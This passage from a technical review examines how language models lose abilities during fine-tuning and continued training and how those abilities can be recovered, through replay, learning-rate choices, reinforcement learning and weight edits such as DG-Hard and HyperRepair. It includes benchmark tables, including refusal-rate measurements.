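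The amount of new text also affected the early drop. A set of 1 billion tokens made the drop smaller, but scores fell in later passes as the model overfitted. With 10 billion tokens, the drop was clear and recovery was slower. The researchers chose 5 billion as the best compromise.

The remedies worked less clearly on Llama-3-8B, a stronger model. After four passes, its average score on medical tasks was slightly lower than before, although its perplexity on medical text had improved a lot. Guo and colleagues suggest this was because they didn't know the mix of Llama 3's pre-training data, so they couldn't reproduce it.

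But the medical training seems to have helped once they fine-tuned the model on each test's training questions. It averaged 76.7%, compared with 69.8% for a copy fine-tuned without the extra medical text. The score just after continued pre-training was a poor guide to how well the model could do after fine-tuning. Over three quarters of the gain again came from MedMCQA, and the score on MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, barely changed, so it isn't clear how broad the improvement was.

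### Learning-rate warm-up and replay

Pre-training often ends at a low learning rate. When developers continue it on new text, they may raise the rate again, which is called re-warming, and then gradually lower it. Guo and colleagues cite Gupta and colleagues, who found that re-warming improved later test scores. They also cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained an English model on German text. With re-warming, gradual lowering of the rate, and replay, the model matched one retrained from the beginning.

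These results measure performance at the end of training, so they don't show whether re-warming makes the early drop deeper or shallower. The same is true of the small gains from re-warming and random replay in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

The learning-rate schedule could also explain part of the drop and rebound. According to the paper's appendix, the rate rose over the first 10% of training, then fell along a cosine curve. In a run of 50 billion tokens, the rate would peak at 5 billion, which is when the researchers took their first score. Scores then recovered as the rate fell, so smaller training steps may have contributed to the recovery, along with any change in the balance between gradients.

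This also complicates the comparison with the remedies. If the shorter runs used the same 10% setting, their learning rate peaked about halfway through the first pass and was already falling when the researchers first scored the models. A cleaner experiment would keep the data fixed, vary only the length and peak of the warm-up, and test often during the first few billion tokens.

The peak learning rate is uncertain because the appendix gives 0.0003 for OpenLLaMA, while the main text gives 0.00003 and reports that the higher rate made the model worse. If the original run used the higher rate, a lower one might have prevented some of the drop.

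The peak learning rate probably matters, since a higher rate deepened the collapse in Palit and colleagues' smaller models. In Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, though, a lower rate only delayed the drop. A long warm-up could therefore also only delay the drop if the rate still reaches the same peak.

Replaying old data can make the drop smaller. Adding text in the same proportions as the pre-training data raised OpenLLaMA's score after the first pass, when the drop would otherwise have been most visible. Palit and colleagues also found that replaying some old facts made the collapse shallower. But Hess and colleagues still saw a severe drop with full replay, so adding more old data may never remove it completely.

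### Task sequences in which accuracy falls to zero and returns

When a model learns a series of tasks, researchers often test it only after each task. They can miss a stability gap within a task this way, but they can see whether training on a later task restores performance on an earlier one. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* reports such a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned it without replay on the eight tasks of TRACE, a continual learning benchmark.

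The first task, C-STANCE, is to identify the attitude a Chinese text expresses towards a topic. The second, FOMC, is to classify statements about US monetary policy. The third, MeetingBank, is to summarize meetings. The fifth, ScienceQA, is to answer science questions, and the sixth is to solve arithmetic problems.

| Task | Just after training on it | After ScienceQA | After arithmetic | After all eight tasks |
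|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | 56.6% | 0% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| FOMC | 71.3% | 0% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| MeetingBank | 74.1% | 70.2% | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| ScienceQA | 59.3% | 59.3% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

Training on arithmetic restored most of the FOMC score (a recovery fraction of 0.88), though arithmetic problems can't have taught the model to interpret monetary policy. The score had already fallen to 29.8% and risen to 37.1% before training on ScienceQA reduced it to zero. It later reached 66.6%, then fell again during the final task.

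The model scored zero on C-STANCE and FOMC after ScienceQA probably because it was no longer answering in a form that the scoring accepted. Both tasks require one of a few fixed labels, so even random guessing among them would score well above zero. Zheng and colleagues note that TRACE's developers had reported similar drops and rebounds.

Training on a later task doesn't always bring a score back. The ScienceQA score, for example, fell to 24.5% and never rose much above its lowest point. The model may have lost the capability, or the later tasks may have lacked whatever would have restored the score. A relearning test on ScienceQA could help distinguish these explanations.

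When the researchers froze the bottom layers, scores no longer fell to zero. With six layers frozen, the FOMC score never fell below 55%, although ScienceQA still ended at 23.9%. The final FOMC scores were almost the same with and without freezing (55.0% and 56.4%), so testing only at the end would not have shown that the model trained without freezing had earlier scored zero.

The tables for the freezing runs may contain a copying error. The C-STANCE scores with one layer frozen and with two layers frozen are identical to two decimal places at seven stages in a row, which is very unlikely in separate training runs.

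### Counting in a multimodal model

The study of image-and-text models by Zhu and colleagues shows more clearly what a later task can undo. They fine-tuned models on bird identification, counting, medical questions, reading text in images, and telling the time from clocks, and after each task they measured the average score on eight benchmarks not used in training.

| Model | Original | Birds | Counting | Medical | Reading text | Clocks |
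|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 76.4 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77.9 | 70.0 | 15.3 | 50.8 | 71.5 | 60.4 |

In runs that trained all the weights, LLaVA-OneVision's recovery fraction was 0.82 after the medical questions but only 0.20 after the clocks. The order of the tasks can therefore determine whether a model appears to have recovered.

The drop after the counting task was uneven across benchmarks. LLaVA-OneVision's score on questions about diagrams fell from 81.4% to 57.9%, then recovered to 80.4% after the medical task. Its score on SeedBench, a broad test of image understanding, barely changed after the counting task, from 72.4% to 71.7%. A general loss of visual ability would probably have lowered both scores substantially.

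Before the counting task, LLaVA-OneVision captioned a picture of knitted boots by describing their material and colour. After counting, some versions began their captions with the number of boots. After the medical questions, they went back to ordinary descriptions. These versions could still recognise boots throughout, but the counting task had made them treat a request for a caption as a request for a number.

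Zhu and colleagues also measured the bias towards number words in captions after each task. In the versions that forgot most, the bias rose sharply after the counting task and fell after the medical one, as the benchmark scores recovered. The medical questions require many kinds of answers, which would explain why they weakened the bias.

Training changes many things at once, so the link could still be a coincidence. Restricting which weights can change gives better evidence. When the researchers trained only the MLP blocks of LLaVA-OneVision's language model, the average score on the eight benchmarks fell to 72.2% after the counting task. When they also froze the matrix through which each MLP block adds its result to the model's internal state, the average was 76.3%, almost the original level. Both versions reached 71.5% on counting, so freezing the matrix prevented most of the drop without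 making the model worse at the new task.

Qwen2.5-VL's score on a bird identification test recovered almost completely after a steep drop. After training on birds, the model identified 93.5% of them correctly. Its score fell to 0.2% after the counting task and was still 12.1% after the medical questions, but it rose to 92.6% after training on reading text. The test has 32 options, so guessing would give about 3%. As with the zeros on TRACE, the below-chance score of 0.2% suggests that the model was failing to give answers in the required form.

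Qwen's drop was much deeper than LLaVA-OneVision's, but the researchers trained Qwen with a learning rate four times higher and a larger batch size, so the comparison can't show whether Qwen is more vulnerable. Training on the counting task lowered Qwen's counting accuracy from 55.6% to 50.6%, which suggests that the training settings suited it badly.

The recovery was not specific to the medical questions. LLaVA-OneVision's general scores also rebounded when, in another order, it was trained on the bird task immediately after counting. In the original order, the scores fell again after the clock task, whose answers also consist of numbers. If a bias towards numbers caused this second drop, number words should have become more likely in captions again. Zhu and colleagues' analysis of captions across tasks stops after the medical questions, so this prediction remains untested.

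## How the starting checkpoint limits what later training restores

Two checkpoints can have the same score and still lose very different amounts when a developer trains them further in the same way. A score describes a model at its present weights, but the damage depends on how quickly performance worsens as the weights move. Watts, Li and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express this with a standard approximation. If further training changes the weights by Δ, the loss on the old data rises by about

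½ · Δᵀ H Δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The approximation assumes that pre-training has lasted long enough to bring the gradient of the old loss close to zero.

For a single weight, the formula for the increase in loss becomes ½hΔ², where h is the curvature and Δ is the change in the weight. Suppose two checkpoints have the same loss, but the first has a curvature of 1 and the second has a curvature of 10. Moving the weight by 0.2 raises the loss by 0.02 at the first, flatter checkpoint and by 0.2 at the second, sharper one.

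Watts and colleagues tested this on models with 20 to 150 million weights. They pre-trained some with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and others with SAM, a method that favours flat regions by reducing the loss at nearby weights where it is high. They then took models with equal pre-training loss and fine-tuned them to a set standard on code or mathematics. Afterwards, the SAM models had a lower loss on the pre-training text than the AdamW models. When the researchers instead matched the amount of pre-training, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on that text by 0.1 for a SAM model and 0.5 for an AdamW model.

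### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pre-training can make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They taught the models to follow instructions using a dataset of conversations, and chose the learning rate that worked best for each checkpoint.

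Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse than that checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science exam questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, meaning that pre-training beyond some point lowers a model's performance after later changes to its weights.

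The effect depended on the task and the model. When the researchers taught OLMo-1B to handle images, its image score kept rising with more pre-training, although some language scores fell. They found no overtraining in a version with 7 billion weights, which was also pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one may not have reached the point where the effect begins.

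To look for a cause, Springer and colleagues pre-trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. They call this progressive sensitivity. At first, the improvement from extra pre-training exceeds the extra damage, but eventually the damage grows faster and the modified model gets worse.

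Their mathematical model shows how this can happen. It is a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, which learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But noise in either layer now passes through the new feature too, which adds about 2dγ²σ, where γ is the size of the noise. The loss after adding noise therefore changes by at least

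(2dγ² − σ) · σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 removes 25 from the loss, and the noise adds 10, so the loss still falls. Learning a feature of strength 1 removes only 1 while the noise adds 2, so the loss rises. Pre-training learns the weak features last, so it first lowers the noisy model's loss and then raises it.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning can offset the extra sensitivity, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each new task, longer pre-training eventually raised the fine-tuned models' perplexity on general text for four of six tasks.

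### Learning rates before and during fine-tuning

The public OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later checkpoints had trained on more tokens and at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes much of the overtraining.

Their argument starts from a known limit on how sharp a region ordinary gradient descent can settle in. If a weight w has the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, each step at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. When h is greater than 2/η, every step increases the magnitude of w, and training moves away from the minimum. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore allows a curvature of up to 20, and a rate of 0.01 allows up to 200. Lowering the rate lets the model move into sharper regions, where later changes do more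 damage.

Language models train on random batches with more complicated optimisers, so this limit may not apply exactly. Rofin and colleagues therefore estimated sharpness directly, by adding noise to checkpoints from five models and measuring how much their predictions changed. For two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate had stayed constant until near the end of training, then fallen. Their sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when it fell. For SmolLM3, the damage from a fixed amount of fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The number of training tokens had been growing throughout, so it can't explain the timing by itself.

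The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate always fell to zero, yet models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive, so the final rate can't explain that difference. The time spent at low rates might, because a longer run with the same shape of schedule has more steps at low rates, and Watts and colleagues found that longer decay phases led to worse forgetting. A cleaner test would take checkpoints from throughout a constant-rate run, give each a decay phase of the same length, and fine-tune them.

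The learning rate in fine-tuning also affects how much general ability a model keeps. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at a range of rates and compared them at the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates had lower average scores on six tests of general ability, which agrees with what Marek and colleagues found when they fine-tuned English models on Spanish. Their internal representations had also moved further from the original ones, and most of that difference appeared early in training.

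Rofin and colleagues argue that, within one step, the movement of the representations grows in proportion to the learning rate, while the reduction in loss grows more slowly. A high rate therefore causes more movement for the same reduction in loss, as does starting from a sharper checkpoint. The measured movement is better evidence than this argument, which covers only single steps and doesn't prove that the totals must differ. With a single weight, for example, one large step and many small ones cover the same distance to the same loss, as long as they don't overshoot the minimum.

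Fine-tuning at a low learning rate can do little harm to general skills. Lin and colleagues (2026), cited by Rofin and colleagues, found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that lower rates partly prevent forgetting and better balance new and general skills. But a rate that is safe for one checkpoint may be too high for a sharper one. Rofin and colleagues' results also don't show how far a developer can lower the rate before the new skill suffers, because they matched their models on training loss and did not compare how well the models performed the new task on unseen examples.

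### Early exposure to the post-training data

How a model is first trained on a subject also affects how well it retains that subject. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. They pre-trained a model with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, mostly general web text. They post-trained it on a smaller set of music texts until its loss on unseen music text stopped improving, then fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of chemistry.

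In some runs, they also mixed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the music text into pre-training, using music collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. Right after post-training, the loss on music was nearly the same whatever the share, so a test at that point would have shown little difference between the models. After the chemistry stage, the loss was lower the more music the model had seen during pre-training.

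The models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, which could explain why they kept more. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every model saw each piece of music text exactly once, either in pre-training or in post-training. For example, one split of 300 million tokens put 75 million (25%) in pre-training and 225 million in post-training. Moving more music text into pre-training raised the loss on music immediately after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage.

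Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to put some, but not all, of the music text in pre-training. That makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after later fine-tuning. But they also report that retention improved consistently as the pre-training share grew, which suggests that a developer who cares only about retention should put all of the music text there.

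They repeated the comparison with four combinations of data, using instruction examples as well as music and chemistry, and tried many training settings for each. In models with 135 million weights, early exposure improved all four combinations' balance between keeping the post-trained ability and learning the new material. In models with a billion weights, pre-trained on 20 billion tokens, it improved the balance for music and for Tulu 3, a modern mixture of instruction data, but made no noticeable difference for FLAN, an older instruction dataset.

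For a larger model, the evidence is only observational. The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured its loss on 50,000 of its instruction examples before and after. Among examples on which the instruction-tuned model did equally well, those that had already been easy for the base model to predict showed about a quarter as much forgetting as those that hadn't. The two groups may differ in other ways, though, so this doesn't show that early exposure protected the easier examples.

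Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network like that of Springer and colleagues. In the simplest case, the strength of a feature is the product of two weights, u · v. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other, so if both are zero, neither ever changes. So if a network learned no music-specific feature in pre-training, it can't gain one in post-training, which can only modify features that other subjects also use. Chemistry training then overwrites these changes. Early exposure to music gives the network a music-specific feature that chemistry training doesn't change. Weights in real networks don't start at exactly zero, and fine-tuning can develop new features, so the protection is probably less complete than in this model.

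These studies of pre-training measure how much performance remains after fine-tuning, but none reports a relearning test. Some of the extra performance loss in the more fragile models could come from knowledge being hidden rather than erased, as in Palit and colleagues' experiments. It is still unknown whether a sharper checkpoint also recovers less.

### Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

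Reinforcement learning experiments test recovery more directly, because researchers can start the same training from many points in a single supervised run. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) did this in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, using a card game in which the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In a separate test they count as 11, 12 and 13, to see whether the model can apply its arithmetic to a new rule. Researchers call such a test "out-of-distribution" because it differs from the training data.

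In supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on the new rule peaked early and then declined, while accuracy on the training rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new rule again, but generally not above the earlier peak. For Llama 3.2 11B, this worked only when reinforcement learning started from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, where accuracy on the training rule was roughly 40% to 80%.

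Supervised training treats only the formula in the training data as correct, even when other formulas would also give 24. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct formula, and Jin and colleagues think this is why it can undo some of the damage.

They attribute the limits of the range to the mix of successes and failures. This kind of training compares each attempt's reward with the expected reward, so the model learns little when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. But if the reward is simply right or wrong, its variance is the same at 20% accuracy as at 80%, so the mix alone doesn't explain why recovery should need at least 40% accuracy.

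A second series of runs, using Qwen2.5 7B and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, showed a similar pattern. The table shows some of the starting checkpoints.

| Supervised checkpoint | Training rule, before RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 300 | 32.1% | 17.5% | 13.2% |
| 500 | 32.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
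| 1,100 | 57.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 1,500 | 61.1% | 14.1% | 7.7% |

Checkpoints 300 and 500 had the same accuracy on the training rule, but reinforcement learning lowered one checkpoint's score on the new rule and raised the other's. Accuracy on the training rule therefore doesn't reliably predict whether recovery will work. Reinforcement learning helped this model when its accuracy was between about 32% and 60% and harmed it above that, a different range from Llama's.

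The test had only 234 questions, so a gap of three percentage points is seven questions and could easily be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any one row. Reinforcement learning raised the new-rule score when it started from any of the eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the five from 1,200 to 1,600.

### Restored skills and new ones

The card game doesn't clearly show that reinforcement learning restored an old skill, because much of the ability that later declined first became visible during supervised fine-tuning. In one supervised run, accuracy on the new rule was 0% at checkpoint 10, when most of the model's attempts were in an invalid format. It reached 16.2% by checkpoint 60, when format errors had almost disappeared, and peaked at 17.5% at checkpoint 140. The model may have already known the arithmetic, but the answer format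 was new to it.

Jin and colleagues' broader experiment is a better test of restoration because it compares the final scores with the original model's. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on worked reasoning examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They did not train it on any of the six benchmarks below.

| Benchmark | Original | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
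|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

The average score has a recovery fraction of 0.85, but this overstates how much lost ability was restored because it includes gains above the original scores on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Those gains offset a lasting loss on IFEval, which had fallen the furthest and barely recovered. If gains count only up to the original score on each benchmark, the fraction is 0.50.

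Even the apparent improvements are uncertain. All the MMLU-Pro scores in the experiment are multiples of one seventieth, which suggests the researchers used just 70 questions. If so, the model ended up answering only three more questions correctly than it did originally.

The smaller Qwen2.5 3B recovered less, with a fraction of 0.36 for the average. Its results also depended on the starting checkpoint. Reinforcement learning raised all four tracked benchmarks when it started from checkpoint 600, but lowered three and left the fourth unchanged when it started from checkpoint 2,400.

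Reinforcement learning can also cause severe damage without prior supervised fine-tuning. When Jin and colleagues applied it to the original Qwen2.5 7B for 400 steps, the safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5. The GPQA score fell to 15.2, below the 25 expected from guessing, so the format of the answers was probably part of the problem.

### Loss of the ability to learn further

Too much supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with a good score but little room to improve. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on mathematics and compared the checkpoints after 2 and 32 passes through the data.

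The two checkpoints scored 15.2% and 15.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, with one attempt per problem, a difference of three problems. But the longer training had made the model far more certain of each token. Its average entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. With several attempts per problem, the longer-trained checkpoint solved 27.0% and the less-trained one solved 30.5%.

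Reinforcement learning then improved the heavily trained model less, both on mathematics and on other tasks. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning a reduced ability to improve through later reinforcement learning. The low entropy may be one reason, because a model that writes almost the same answer every time produces few alternatives for the training to reward.

They also found that the heavily trained model had larger gradients during reinforcement learning even though its weights moved less, possibly because successive gradients conflicted and partly cancelled out. Gradient size is therefore not a good sign that a model is still learning.

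Stopping supervised training earlier is not always better. A checkpoint with less training than either of these had an entropy of 0.281 but scored only 9.7% on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues argue that such a model may not yet have the skills that reinforcement learning needs to build on. Jin and colleagues likewise found that recovery works best from intermediate checkpoints.

A model can fail to regain an old skill even while it is still learning. In the Qwen card-game runs, reinforcement learning from checkpoint 1,500 raised accuracy on the training rule from 61.1% to 67.5%, while accuracy on the new rule fell from 14.1% to 7.7%. Because the model improved on the training rule, the only one rewarded, loss of plasticity can't explain this result, and a lack of useful rewards can't fully explain it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to report accuracy on both rules for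 every starting checkpoint and run a relearning test on the old skill wherever reinforcement learning had failed to restore it.

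## Restoring lost scores by editing the weights

Editing a model's weights can restore a lost score without using any examples of the lost ability, so it is a useful test of what caused the loss. If removing part of a fine-tuning update restores the score, that part was contributing to the loss, and any new skill that remains does not require that part.

Restoring lost scores by editing the weights is a weaker test of what the damaged model still knew, because most edits use the original weights to decide what to remove and so could put back a fact that fine-tuning had overwritten. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting neurons, which used no weights from the original model.

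### Averaging old and new weights

Interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the old and new weights, keeps a share α of the fine-tuning update. Suppose the update moved two weights, x and y, from 0 to 1. The change in x lowers the new task's loss, (1 − x)², but the change in y raises the old task's loss, y². Interpolation sets both weights to α.

| α | New skill kept | Old damage repaired |
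|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 94% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The midpoint repairs more than half the damage and keeps more than half the new skill because each loss is nearly flat close to its minimum, so a small move away from the minimum raises the loss only slightly. But resetting y alone would repair all the damage and keep all the new skill. More elaborate edits are designed to find the equivalent of y in a real model.

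In a real network, the average can also be worse than both models. Abro and Tahir tested interpolation with α = 0.5, a method known as WiSE-FT. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on WikiQA, a question-answering task, its score on the ARC science questions rose from 86.4% to 89.9%, but the averaged model scored 80.7%. *MergeTune* seeks a better compromise in models that combine images and text. It trains the fine-tuned model further to find weights with low-loss paths to both the original and the fine-tuned solutions, so it is not purely an edit.

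Results from related methods are mixed. *MergeBench* (2025), which compared ways to combine several fine-tuned models, found less forgetting when the methods scaled the updates down more. Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging models does not yet reliably reduce forgetting. *Forget About It* (2025) averages the weights during fine-tuning instead of afterwards and reports cases where this did no better than replay.

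### Filtering the update

The method in *Spectral Unforgetting*, called DG-Hard, is more selective. It needs only the original and fine-tuned weights, and edits each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the original matrix from the fine-tuned one to get the update, Δ = W_ft − W_base.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write Δ as a sum of terms, s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each term responds to one direction in the layer's input (v) and changes one direction in its output (u). The singular value s is the strength of the term.
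3. Drop every term whose singular value is below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.858 times the median singular value.
4. Add the remaining terms, Δ*, to the original matrix: W* = W_base + Δ*.

Suppose a square matrix has the singular values 12, 5, 1.5, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The median is 1, so the threshold is 2.858, and the edit keeps only the first two terms.

The threshold comes from random-matrix theory. If the entries of a large matrix are independent noise, all its singular values fall below a known limit, so any value clearly above the limit must reflect some structure. Abro and Tahir assume that the new skill lies in a few strong terms, and that training on small random batches adds noise across the rest. In one matrix from Llama 3.2 3B, only 30 of 3,072 terms exceeded the threshold, and the singular values of the others closely matched the prediction for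 noise. That match doesn't show that the weak terms caused the damage, or that they contain nothing useful. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that the method can fail when a useful skill is spread over many weak terms.

The edit is also large. For Qwen fine-tuned on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, it shortened the update to 31% of its original length, removing about 90% of its squared size. For Llama fine-tuned on medical questions, it removed about 97% of the update's squared size. The repaired models are therefore much closer to the original weights than the fine-tuned ones were.

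### Measuring repair without rewarding reversion

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven tasks each. They tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and language understanding. Thirteen of the models lost at least three percentage points on at least one benchmark.

The measure uses harmonic means to combine four quantities: the share of damage healed, the share of gains preserved, how many of the scores unchanged by fine-tuning stayed within three points of the original, and performance on the target task relative to the fine-tuned model. A method that gets zero on any of the four therefore gets zero overall.

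| Method | Damage healed | Gains preserved | Unchanged scores kept | Target-task score kept | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 85.4% | 97.3% | 83.3 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 76.3% | 55.8% | 90.2% | 97.5% | 76.4 |
| FAPM | 86.9% | −6.2% | 97.6% | 77.8% | 0 |
| Original model restored | 100% | 0% | 100% | 78% | 0 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from its definitions and scores. A model with none of the fine-tuning would reach 78% on the target-task measure, so that is the lowest sensible reference point, and DG-Hard's 97.3% is less impressive than it looks. Fine-tuning on ReClor, a set of logic questions, raised Llama's score on that task from 48.6% to 68.0%, and the repair lowered it to 60.4%. By the paper's measure, the repair kept 89% of the target-task score, but it lost 39% of the gain from fine-tuning.

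Some of the preserved gains may also come from changes in answer format. Qwen's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, rose from 51% to between 85% and 88% after each of the seven tasks. Qwen is unlikely to have learned the same missing ability from tasks as different as medical questions and pronoun resolution, so the original model was probably losing marks for how it answered.

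### Failures on individual benchmarks

The largest recovery came after Qwen was fine-tuned on medical questions. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard raised it to 81.6%, and interpolation raised it to 85.9%. Before these repairs, the model could still solve 26.4% of the problems in Math-500, which are harder, so much of the GSM8K drop probably came from failing to answer in the required format.

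Other scores got worse when the researchers applied DG-Hard.

| Qwen fine-tuned on | Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | After DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 47.7% | 47.1% | 28.9% |
| ReClor | GSM8K | 93.0% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| RTE (judging whether one text implies another) | ARC | 86.4% | 77.1% | 75.2% |

The TriviaQA result is the most worrying, because fine-tuning had done almost no harm there and the repair caused an 18-point loss. Fine-tuning had left 41 cases unchanged, and in six of them, including this one, the edited model scored at least three points below the original.

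DG-Hard's advantage also depended on the model. On a score that balances general performance against performance on the target task, it beat interpolation on six of the seven Qwen models and tied on the other. On Llama, interpolation won four times, DG-Hard won once, and they tied twice. Each result comes from a single training run, so it isn't clear how much of this difference would remain across repeated runs.

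### Effects on safety behaviour

Abro and Tahir measured how often six of the 14 models refused harmful requests, how often they refused safe ones unnecessarily, and how harmful their answers were. None of the fine-tuning data was about safety. Training on Winogrande lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and DG-Hard raised it to 84.0%, a recovery fraction of 0.68. Qwen's rate fell from 96.0% to 81.0%, then rose to 94.5% after the edit. Developers can also restore refusals by further training, but DG-Hard used no safety examples.

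After training on WikiQA, Qwen's refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the edit reduced it to 4.0%. This is good evidence that the edit reverses changes in either direction, though any move back towards the original weights might do the same.

On the medical model, the edit lowered refusal of harmful requests from 99.5% to 91.5%, below the original model's 95.0%. Some of that gap may be noise, since the unchanged original model scored 96.0%, 97.0% and 95.0% in the three comparisons. Still, a developer can't assume from the average results that the edit is safe for a particular model. The researchers report no safety results for interpolation, so it is unclear whether the filtering mattered or a simple average would have worked as well.

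### Generating a repair from activations

HyperRepair attaches a small network that corrects the fine-tuned model's internal state and leaves its weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues first run 150 unlabelled general prompts through the original and fine-tuned models. At each layer, they average the difference between the two models' activations at the last token and record the direction and size of that average. These measurements form the model's activation fingerprint.

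A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the fingerprint and produces all the weights of the small side network. The side network has about 10 million weights, or 0.13% as many as the main model. It reads the activations at six layers and computes a correction c(x) for the prompt x:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) · c(x)

Here h is the model's final hidden state, and λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate should be near 1 on general prompts and near 0 on prompts from the new domain, where the fine-tuned model should work as before.

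For the main test, the researchers trained the hypernetwork on models fine-tuned for nine domains. They then used it to generate repairs for models fine-tuned for three other domains: sorting contract clauses, recognising requests to a voice assistant, and reasoning about a passage (DROP). The repairs raised the average general score from about 82.5% to 93.4% of the original models' score, while keeping 99.5% of the domain score.

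| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Best competing method | HyperRepair | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 57.0 (FAPM) | 61.2 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 (CorDA-KPM) | 51.2 | 0.50 |

By this report's calculation from the published scores, editing the weights restored 62% of the loss across both models, or 47% without the gains that took some benchmarks above their original scores.

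Such gains are likely because only the fine-tuning domains were held out. The researchers trained the side networks and the hypernetwork on about 71,000 labelled examples for the same 15 general benchmarks they used in the test, although the training examples for one coding benchmark came from a different collection. For example, the Qwen model fine-tuned on DROP had lost almost nothing, averaging 63.1 against the original model's 63.3, yet the repair raised its average to 66.7. Attaching a trained side network to the original model would show how much of the other models' improvement was also new learning.

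Much of the repair also doesn't depend on what each model lost. When the researchers gave every Qwen model the same side network, without using fingerprints, the average general score was only 2.24 points lower than with the full repair. The full repair had added about 7.2 points, so roughly 70% of the gain came from a correction common to all the models.

One result does suggest that a damaged model had kept some of its mathematical ability. After training on voice-assistant requests, Qwen scored zero on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the repair raised its score to 35.8%, close to the original 39.3%. A side network this small is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics, so it probably relied on what the larger model could still do. But on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the three Llama models stayed between 28% and 39% after repair, far below the original 64%.

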